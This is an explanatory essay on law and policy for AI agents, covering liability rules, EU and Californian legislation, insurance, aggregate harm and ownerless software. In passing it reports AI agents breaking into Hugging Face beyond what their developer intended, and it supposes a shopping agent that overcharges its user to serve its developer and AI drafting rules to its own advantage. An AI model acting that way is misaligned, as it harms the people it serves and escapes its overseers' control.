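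Suppose a developer can spend €300,000 on an extra test that lowers the chance of its agent causing a €50 million loss from 3% to 1%. The test reduces the expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) from €1.5 million to €500,000. If strangers bear the loss, the developer has no financial reason to run the test. If the developer has to compensate them, the test saves it an average of €1 million in compensation.

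Liability has to fall on a person or a company. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human assistant who is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150. The assistant may owe the extra $50, and knowing this encourages care. Software has nothing to lose, so liability can't encourage it to be careful in the same way.

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Either rule gives the developer above a reason to run the test, if courts can judge care accurately. Product liability covers harm from defective products. Some of its legal tests for defective design are close to negligence, although lawyers often call it strict liability.

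Strict liability has an advantage over negligence when the danger lies in doing something at all. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a truck driver who takes a long route to the shop because it is prettier, which adds a little risk for pedestrians. Few judges would let a jury call that negligent, but a driver who had to pay for every accident might take the short route. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, similarly argues that if current science cannot predict or prevent some dangerous AI behaviour, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

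Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the proposal for law-following AI, replies that releasing a dangerous model can be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use can be negligent too. He also objects that strict liability does not account for benefits to other people. An open model that finds software flaws might help a few attackers and many more defenders, but its developer would have to pay for the damage from attacks without earning anything from the defence.

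His reply is convincing for a single model with a known and serious danger. It is less convincing for aggregate harm, which depends largely on how many systems are active, because a court would not consider it careless to deploy one more purchasing agent.

Victims may also struggle to prove negligence, because the developer holds most of the evidence and employs many of the experts. Ramakrishnan suggests that a victim should be able to reach a jury by showing only that a model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. This would give law-following AI a role even in courts that refuse to treat agents as legal actors, because an agent's lawbreaking would count as evidence of its developer's negligence.

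Any liability rule can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Thorough testing creates records that a plaintiff can use to show that the developer knew about a risk. A developer may even prefer to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because the victim of a cyberattack would then find it very hard to prove which model the attacker had used. If the developer ran the model on its own servers instead, its logs might contain the proof. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments also need the power to check developers before any harm occurs.

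### The EU's rules for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024), the directive's preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

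An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product may change as it learns and how other products connected to it may foreseeably affect it. A manufacturer that tested its agent only in isolation could therefore have trouble defending the agent's safety.

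The directive also makes proof easier. If the software in an insulin pump gives a patient ten times the normal dose, the court presumes a defect because the malfunction is obvious. It also presumes one if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

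Manufacturers are not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. This defence could matter a great deal for AI because a developer might use it for behaviour that surprised the whole field, although member states may exclude it for some products. If an update or the lack of a safety update caused the defect, a manufacturer that still controls its software cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale.

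The directive's main limit is the kind of damage it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, and the losses that follow from these. The directive excludes property and data used for work. A pedestrian injured by a robotaxi could claim, but tenants who overpaid rent because of pricing software could not, nor could a company such as Hugging Face after an intrusion.

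A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of the people this leaves out. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes the directive's planned common rules on disclosing information and proving fault-based claims when an AI system causes damage. The European Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, so a business that suffers a purely financial loss must rely on its contracts and on national law, which differs between the 27 member states.

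### AB 316 and the Hawley–Murphy bill

In some US states, it is still unclear whether software counts as a product. Even if it does, product liability usually requires a sale or commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan notes that it therefore does not cover models that developers use only internally, as in most of the Hugging Face attack.

California made a narrower change with AB 316, in force since January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no example of a defendant winning with this argument, but it described Air Canada's attempt. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim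 a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay and called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

Industry groups feared that AB 316 would exclude useful evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. This is fair, but it means AB 316 has little effect on harm that many systems cause together. A clinic could not blame its AI purchasing agent for a shortage, but it could still show that the shortage would have happened without its order.

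In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a federal bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises two main provisions. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.

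The provision on developers would close much of the gap exposed by the summer's intrusions, in which neither company intended its agents to break in. A prosecutor could focus on what the company knew and which safeguards it used. But the bill would not address harm that agents cause by lawful means.

Other proposals go beyond hacking. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). President Trump has repeatedly opposed more regulation of AI, so none of these bills is certain to become law.

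### Contracts that move the bill

A developer can use its contracts to pass liability on to customers. Suppose a clinic pays a developer €12,000 a year for an AI purchasing agent, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the agent makes a mistake that costs the clinic €400,000, the clinic bears €388,000 of the loss.

A patient who never signed the clinic's contract with the developer is not bound by it and can still sue the developer. But the contract may include an indemnity, which requires the clinic to reimburse the developer for such claims. The clinic then bears the cost, even though only the developer can retrain the model. Sometimes the clinic should pay, for example if it switched off a safety feature.

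The EU's directive prevents manufacturers from using contract terms to limit or exclude what they owe an injured person, but it leaves companies fairly free to divide the cost among themselves. For instance, a large manufacturer can agree in advance not to recover money from a small software supplier whose component was defective. A customer that substantially modifies an AI system outside the developer's control and then puts it on the market is liable as its manufacturer, even if it didn't intend to become one.

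### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a firm with $5 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend $60 million to remove the risk, even though society would gain $940 million if it did. If the possible harm rose to $500 billion, the firm's expected liability would still be $50 million.

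Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here, because under negligence a careful firm might pay nothing. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table below add each programme's cost to the expected liability and the expected harm, respectively.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Firm's expected total under strict liability | Society's expected total |
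|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability, the firm chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for society. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if it expected courts to accept that as reasonable care, because it would then pay only $50 million. This partly supports Ramakrishnan's argument. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the firm would do better to ignore the standard, spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy, because its expected total cost would be $60 million instead of $200 million.

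Building better values into the system does not avoid this problem, because the firm also decides how much to spend on instilling them.

The problem may get worse after an accident. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused so much harm that the damages would bankrupt it, but has not yet lost in court. Further damages would cost it little, so it might take even larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

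### Damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary compensation fails in such cases. He writes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would exceed both the company's assets and any plausible insurance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes collecting some of the expected cost earlier through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. A court would award them when an AI system caused a smaller harm that the company could pay for and that could easily have been far worse.

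The firm with $5 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm faces expected liability $950 million below the expected harm. If the same flaw also has a 50% chance of causing a small accident first, punitive damages of $1.9 billion for that accident would close the gap, since half of $1.9 billion is $950 million. If the small accident had only a 10% chance, the damages would have to be $9.5 billion, which is more than the firm has. The small accident must be at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe for damages the firm can pay to close the gap fully.

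In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that his scheme deters large incidents only when smaller, more likely ones accompany them. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give courts no near miss to punish. A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of large ones, so Weil would set damages highest where the same precautions prevent both.

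American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, a $1.9 billion award would be 190 times that. The court has sometimes also considered the harm a defendant's conduct was likely to cause, which would help Weil. Still, it would be very hard to prove to a court that a $10 million accident revealed a 1% chance of a $100 billion one.

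### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to a summary of his talk in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer covering the whole $100 billion would charge the firm at least $1 billion. If the insurer lowered the premium to $200 million when the firm cut its risk to 0.2%, the firm would have a reason to spend up to $800 million on safety.

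The discount depends on the insurer being able to tell a careful firm from a careless one. If it could not, it would charge both the same price. The firm would then have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because an accident would no longer cost it the $5 billion it owns.

As O'Keefe and colleagues noted, cyber insurance seems to have done little to improve security. Ramakrishnan cites a forthcoming article by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that draws on cybersecurity to describe the limits of liability and insurance in making AI safe. Cyber insurers at least have many past claims to learn from, whereas insurers of AI catastrophes would have almost none and would know far less about the models than their clients.

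Compulsory insurance could still help with moderate harms by ensuring that victims are paid, and an insurer's refusal to cover a model might warn regulators about it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks liability can do much more and opposes treating it as a stopgap until regulation arrives. But his proposals depend on courts and insurers estimating the same risks that a regulator would have to assess.

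### Losses too small to sue over

Liability also fails when each victim loses very little. If an AI system costs a million people €50 each, the total harm is €50 million. But if a lawsuit costs €2,000, nobody will sue alone, and the company responsible pays nothing.

Many victims may not know they have lost money. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item for $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because its developer has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would break a duty of loyalty. The user sees a purchase below their $500 limit and knows of no reason to complain. An agent that put its user's interests first would prevent the loss, which liability is unlikely to do.

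Collective actions solve part of the problem. If one organisation could sue for all one million victims at a cost of €2 million, the case would cost €2 per person. US tenants used this approach in the RealPage litigation. But some European procedures require each victim to sign up. If only 30,000 did, their claims would total €1.5 million, which is less than the cost of the case, so it would not be worth bringing.

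The Product Liability Directive allows representatives to bring claims for injured people, but it does not cover a purely financial loss of €50. Victims would have to sue on another ground, such as competition or consumer law. A public authority that can fine the company may be more useful, because it does not have to find the victims first.

### When nobody knows whose product did it

Sometimes victims know what kind of product harmed them but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered claims from women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. The daughters developed tumours many years later, when most could not discover which of roughly 200 manufacturers had supplied the drug. The court allowed them to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of it. Each company that could not prove it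 had not supplied the drug their mothers took would pay damages in proportion to its market share.

This rule could work for some AI systems. Suppose four developers sell home assistants with the same security flaw, and criminals use the flaw to take €10,000 each from 1,000 people. The criminals erase the records, so no victim can show which assistant the criminals used. A developer with 40% of the market would pay €4 million of the €10 million, which is probably close to the harm its own product made possible.

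The rule works best for identical products. All DES had the same formula, but AI agents differ in their models, instructions and tools, and one developer's agent may be ten times as dangerous as another's. The rule also assumes that every defendant sold a defective product.

US courts have relaxed the rules on proof in other ways, most importantly in asbestos cases. Ramakrishnan gives examples of judges being more lenient about causation once a plaintiff had strong evidence of carelessness. This might help a victim of several careless developers, but it does not help when everyone was careful.

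### A thousand reasonable orders

In the clinic example, 1,000 purchasing agents each ordered 60 packs of an antibiotic, and 10,000 patients went untreated. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action, and every clinic can truthfully answer that it would have.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that handles this better. Under it, an action counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some group of actions that was enough to cause the harm. Any 500 of the orders would have emptied the wholesalers' warehouses, while 499 of them would have left 60 packs. Every order therefore passes the test, so a court could find that each clinic contributed to the shortage. It still could not find the clinics negligent, because ordering more was sensible for each of them.

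A court could hold the 500 clinics that received the packs liable for the full harm without requiring proof of fault. Each clinic's share would be 20 untreated patients. But without its extra order, each clinic would have left 20 of its own patients untreated. A clinic that gave both groups of patients equal weight would have no reason to order less.

Dividing liability per pack works better. A clinic that took only 20 extra packs, enough to last through the closure, would be liable for about 7 patients instead of 20. But its agent would need to know the charge when it placed the order, and a court wouldn't set the charge until years later. A charge announced in advance would in effect be a tax on stockpiling, and a regulator able to set one in time could probably also cap the orders.

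Liability is more useful if someone controlled many of the agents. If one company built all 1,000, a patient could argue that the agents shared a defect and that a better design would have prevented the shortage. The untreated patients suffered personal injury, which the EU's directive covers, and the company could have foreseen that its agents would compete for the same stock. The argument fails if 40 companies built 25 agents each, because the warehouses would still have emptied if any one company's agents had been absent.

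Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, similarly distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share rules, and those in which agents meet on open infrastructure. Any single organisation has less control in each successive type, and some failures come from interactions that no single organisation can control. A court can blame a company for not using a control it had, but it cannot do so for these failures because no company had a control to use.

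Legislators could make more parties responsible for the combined effect of many systems. Wholesalers see all the orders for a medicine, and a platform sees all the agents trading on it. If the law required them to watch for dangerous totals and ration when necessary, a patient could sue a wholesaler that ignored one. Liability would then enforce a system-level rule.

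## The EU AI Act and the speed of lawmaking

A court cannot enforce a wholesaler's duty to ration medicines until a legislature has created that duty, and legislatures are slow. For example, the European Commission proposed the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose AI models under it until August 2026. By then the models had changed a great deal, and the EU had postponed some of the Act's most demanding duties.

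### Five years of one law

The proposal classified AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. Legislators added some during the negotiations, and argued about them much more after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In December 2023 they reached a deal that imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

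The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, eight months after the Commission proposed it and six days before the original deadline.

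METR's time horizon is one measure of how far AI advanced in the meantime. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

| Date | Stage of the law | A leading model's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Proposal | Under a minute (GPT-3) |
| March 2023 | Negotiations | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) |
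| February 2026 | Negotiations on the delay | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the one for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They are uncertain, because METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a quarter, and it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. Most of the tasks are also technical and have clear answers, and a model that succeeds half the time is not yet dependable.

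The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends heavily on the period measured. In METR's January figures, time horizons doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, but every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. If either rate continued through the Omnibus's 16-month delay, time horizons would grow about 44-fold or about 6-fold, respectively. Even at the slower rate, the systems of December 2027 would be very different from those the legislators had in mind.

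Some rules, such as a ban on social scoring, stay relevant over a longer time horizon because they work the same way however capable the software is. The 10²⁵ threshold for training compute will probably age worse, because developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it is used, which doesn't add to its training compute.

### Agents and combinations of systems

The Act does not mention AI agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. The Act still fits the summer's intrusions poorly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a few weeks before the Commission gained its power to impose fines. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

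The Act does a little to address harm from several systems interacting. A high-risk system must withstand errors arising from its interaction with other systems, and its provider, when monitoring it after sale, must analyse how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. But the Omnibus postponed both duties. They also apply only to high-risk systems, which would not normally include the clinics' purchasing agents or most landlords' pricing software.

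The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks from the capabilities of a single model. A company whose model ran all the clinics' purchasing agents might have to consider the agents' combined effect, but if the models came from separate suppliers, each supplier could assess its own model correctly and still miss that effect.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes somewhat further. Under the code, developers looking for systemic risks should consider tendencies such as disregard for legal duties and collusion with other AI systems. This is probably the closest the EU has come to asking for law-following AI, although a duty to consider a tendency is much weaker than a duty to prevent it.

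### Who fills the gaps

Faster legislatures would still leave gaps in the law. *Law Enforcement under Incomplete Law* (Katharina Pistor and Chenggang Xu, 2002) compares the institutions that can deal with these gaps. A legislature can amend the law, a court can interpret it when someone brings a case, and a regulator can make detailed rules and enforce them on its own initiative.

Relying on courts alone to fill gaps in the law can weaken deterrence, as *Enforcement Failure under Incomplete Law* (2009) argues. Suppose a company can earn €30 million by releasing an agent that will cost other people €100 million. If the law clearly makes the company pay for that harm, the company will not release the agent. If the agent is so new that there is only a 20% chance that a court will apply the law to it, the company expects to pay €20 million and releases it.

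A regulator could stop the release before anyone is hurt. A legislature can also act in advance, but only by passing a general rule, and a court usually has to wait for a claimant. But prevention is expensive, and a regulator may stop useful activities by mistake. If the regulator could not tell the harmful agent from nine harmless ones, each worth €15 million to society, stopping all ten would prevent €100 million of harm but lose €135 million of benefits.

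Pistor and Xu argue that regulators do better than courts when the harm to outsiders could be large and the dangerous actions are similar enough to describe in advance. They base this mainly on the history of financial markets in England, the United States and Germany, where regulators gained both powers after courts proved ineffective.

Tests of an agent's hacking ability meet both conditions fairly well. The tests resemble one another and can seriously harm outsiders, and a regulator could require isolation and monitoring for each one. The harms an AI office assistant might cause are much harder to list, so courts will probably have to deal with most of them. Harm from many actions combined meets the first condition but often not the second, because each purchase or price looks ordinary. A regulator would have to describe the dangerous total instead, such as orders that exceed the available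 stock.

### Broad standards, delegated rules and codes

Legislators can reduce the need for amendments by writing broad standards. The AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not list every risk or precaution. This duty can cover an agent that nobody had thought of in 2023. But a developer cannot be sure how much it must do to comply, and a regulator that demands more may have to defend its interpretation in court.

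Lawmakers can also delegate some changes to the Commission. It may change the 10²⁵ threshold or add uses to the high-risk list without a new act, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This is much faster than the Omnibus, but the Commission can add uses only in eight areas the Act already lists. It could not use this power to cap what 1,000 purchasing agents buy.

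Codes of practice are meant to be faster still. Independent experts began drafting the code for general-purpose models in autumn 2024 but finished about two months after the Act's deadline. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act, so the code mainly gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply.

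Faster rulemaking sacrifices some legitimacy. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to developers' own values largely because elected bodies enact it. A code that experts write after consulting companies has less of that advantage, although an elected legislature asked for it.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a system meant to be both fast and democratic. They argue that governments lack the technical ability to turn their aims into detailed requirements for AI, and that industry standards leave decisions about values to people whom voters cannot remove.

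In their system, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents among autonomous vehicles. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome, and audits them afterwards. Every company in the regulated industry must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete, which should encourage them to invent cheaper and better methods of supervision. A regulator of banks, for instance, could build software that continually samples the banks' transactions and tests their AI systems. A private regulator could also work in many countries under separate licences and adjust its services to each government's requirements.

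Competition could just as easily lower standards, because companies would prefer a lenient regulator. Preventing this depends on the government's audits, which require some of the expertise the government was supposed to lack. This does not defeat the proposal, because measuring an outcome is usually easier than designing the method that achieves it. But relying on audits makes the system much better suited to frequent, visible accidents than to rare catastrophes, which a government might not observe until too late. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work everywhere. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system could well regulate.

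Dividing an industry among several regulators also makes aggregate harm harder to detect. Suppose four private regulators each supervised 250 of the 1,000 clinics. Each would see extra orders for 15,000 packs and a wholesale stock of 30,000, and conclude that there was plenty, even though the orders would total 60,000. The government would have to require the four to share their figures, or add them up itself.

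### What California adopted

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, started out fairly close to this model. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have protected companies from claims for injury or property damage unless they had acted intentionally.

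The committee shared the worry that competition would lower standards. Its analysis also described a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, deploys it anyway, and owes nothing when a pedestrian dies. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's successive versions. Legislators first reduced the bill's protection for developers to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut, and later removed it. Another version would have created a state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written a minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard. Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the standards, a change the software trade group BSA welcomed.

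Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, a state agency designates "independent verification organizations" and may suspend them. These organizations must remain independent of the companies they assess. Companies don't have to hire a verifier, and those that do may not pay it an amount that depends on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

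California therefore adopted state approval of private overseers, but it did not adopt government-set outcomes or require companies to hire an overseer. A company might still pay for an audit to reassure customers or a court, but the audit could leave a record of faults the company had failed to fix. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors but does not require companies to use one. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that industry could not be expected to "simply grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported.

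Verifiers may also find it difficult to stay independent. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The findings were unflattering to OpenAI, and the free credits do not show that it influenced them. But a small verifier that cannot afford such an investigation depends on the goodwill of the company it is investigating.

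SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers. Nine days after signing it, Newsom ordered the agency to finish by May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside leading AI companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify. An executive can evidently speed up the implementation of a law once the legislature has passed it, but making audits compulsory would probably take another statute.

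### Systems that search for loopholes

AI may widen the gap between law and technology by finding flaws in laws faster than legislatures can repair them. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) borrow a term from computer security, where a zero-day is a software flaw that its makers have had no time to fix. A legal zero-day is a discovery about how existing laws work that takes effect without a court case, seriously disrupts government or society, and takes weeks or months to correct. It must also come from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute does not count.

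Their main example is from Australia. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but in 2017 several members discovered they held a second citizenship under another country's law. The resulting crisis lasted about 18 months and threatened the government's majority. The example fits the definition imperfectly, because the deputy prime minister lost his seat only after the High Court ruled on his case. Still, the flaw had existed for over a century, and no one had to break a law to expose it.

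To test whether AI systems could find such flaws, lawyers made small changes to real legislation that looked harmless but stopped an important part of it from working. In one case, changes to a few definitions legalized conduct the law was meant to prohibit. The researchers asked six models to review the altered texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini did worst, at 1.85%. The margin of error for every model included a score of zero, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

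Sadler and Sherburn write that the models did much worse than legal experts would, but they report no experts' scores on the same puzzles. All six models date from mid-2025, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Real legislation is longer and more complex than the shortened texts in the test, which makes flaws harder to find, but it may contain many.

A low success rate is not very reassuring either, because software can easily try again many times. If a model had a 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw on each independent attempt, it would find it at least once in 30 attempts about 96% of the time. Someone would then have to separate the real flaw from the false alarms.

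Law-following AI offers little protection here, since using a flaw in a law may be legal. An agent that respected the law's purpose might decline to use the flaw, and one with fuller values might report it to the legislature. But the law's purpose can be hard to establish when the flaw comes from two statutes that different parliaments passed decades apart.

Governments can run the same search. A parliamentary drafter could give a bill to several models before the vote and correct the flaws they find. This should remove many of the flaws that similar models would find later, but a statute may last for decades, and better models may find others. Existing laws are harder to protect because a government needs time to amend them even after it discovers a flaw.

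### Systems that write the law

AI systems are also starting to write laws. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023 and that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally. The US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use AI to draft regulations.

A system that drafts rules for AI could favour itself or other systems. Kolt imagines an agent that writes lenient cryptocurrency regulations to make it easier for agents to trade online. His closest existing example is Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, to which several Claude models contributed at Anthropic's invitation. Nothing in the example suggests that they added anything to their own advantage.

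Errors may be a more immediate problem than self-interest. If a legislature and a court both rely on the same underlying model, the court may repeat a mistake in the statute instead of catching it. Their separation would then protect much less than it appears to.

Lawmaking can also become too fast. Kolt points out that AI systems could change rules so quickly that people would not know what the law was on a given day. An AI purchasing agent could check the current limit before every order, but a pharmacist could not plan next month's stock around a limit that kept changing. Some of the delay in legislation gives people time to learn the rules and object to them.

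In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a longer-term danger. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, so institutions could drift away from human interests as AI systems take over this work, even if no AI system plans it. In a passage Kolt quotes, they warn that the legal system could become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans".

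Most people already find tax law incomprehensible and rely on accountants. But other people can check an accountant's work, and a legislature can simplify a tax it no longer understands. If the law became something only AI systems could understand, people would have to trust one system's account of what another had written. This may not happen, and elections would still give governments a reason to keep the law readable. But the possibility suggests that law cannot substitute for human values in AI systems if those systems also decide what goes into the law.

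### Whether AI can speed up the law

AI could help governments catch up by comparing a bill with thousands of existing provisions, summarising public comments and drafting amendments overnight. For the AI Act, though, this would have saved less time than one might expect. The Commission finished its draft in April 2021. Legislators then took about 32 months to agree and another 8 to complete the formalities. They also chose a transition period, which meant the Commission could not fine model developers for a further 24 months.

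Better drafting tools would not settle a disagreement about which uses of AI are too dangerous. They might have helped more with the delayed technical standards, although the people who write those standards also have to agree on them.

Enforcement is more promising. Kolt suggests that AI agents could detect fraud and tax evasion. A similar system could add up the clinics' orders as they arrived and warn a medicines regulator within minutes. But a warning is not much use to a regulator that has to wait six weeks for the power to impose a cap.

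A legislature could grant that authority in advance. For example, a statute could let the regulator cap extra purchases of any medicine as soon as the week's orders exceeded the wholesalers' stock. The cap would expire after seven days unless the regulator renewed it, so a false alarm would delay some orders by at most a week. The legislature would not need to predict which medicine would run short or which agents would buy it.

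## Tornado Cash and software beyond one country's reach

A cap on medicine purchases works because wholesalers have to obey it. Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that the US government sanctioned in 2022, relies on software that no company operates and nobody can stop. It is far simpler than an AI system, but governments may eventually face AI agents with no owner, and its case is probably the best-documented attempt to apply law to ownerless software.

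### Code that nobody can change

Every payment on Ethereum, the network Tornado Cash started on, appears in a permanent public record called a blockchain. Anyone who connects an address to a person can see everything that person has paid and received through that address. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that breaks this trail. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool of other people's deposits and later withdraws the same sum to a new address.

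The software has to confirm that the person withdrawing has made a deposit without revealing which one. When a user makes a deposit, their computer generates a secret and publishes a code calculated from it. To withdraw, the user supplies a mathematical proof that they know the secret behind one of the unspent codes, without showing which. Ethereum also charges a fee for the withdrawal, and paying it from the old address would link the withdrawal to the deposit. Users can instead hire a relayer, who pays the fee and keeps a small share of the money.

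A user's anonymity depends on how many deposits the pool holds. An investigator with no other clues has a one in five chance of matching a withdrawal to its deposit if the pool holds five deposits, and a one in 5,000 chance if it holds 5,000.

The pools are smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that run automatically when someone uses them. The developers of Tornado Cash could originally update the pools. In 2020 they gave up this power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least 20 contracts permanently immutable. After that, nobody could change or remove those contracts, or prevent a customer from using them.

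Some customers had good reasons for wanting privacy. One donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the donation back to him. North Korean hackers also used the pools to hide where their stolen cryptocurrency came from before cashing it out. Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper* reports the official allegation that criminals laundered $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea.

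### Sanctions on something nobody owns

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which prohibited people under US jurisdiction from dealing with it. The listing covered the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Six users sued.

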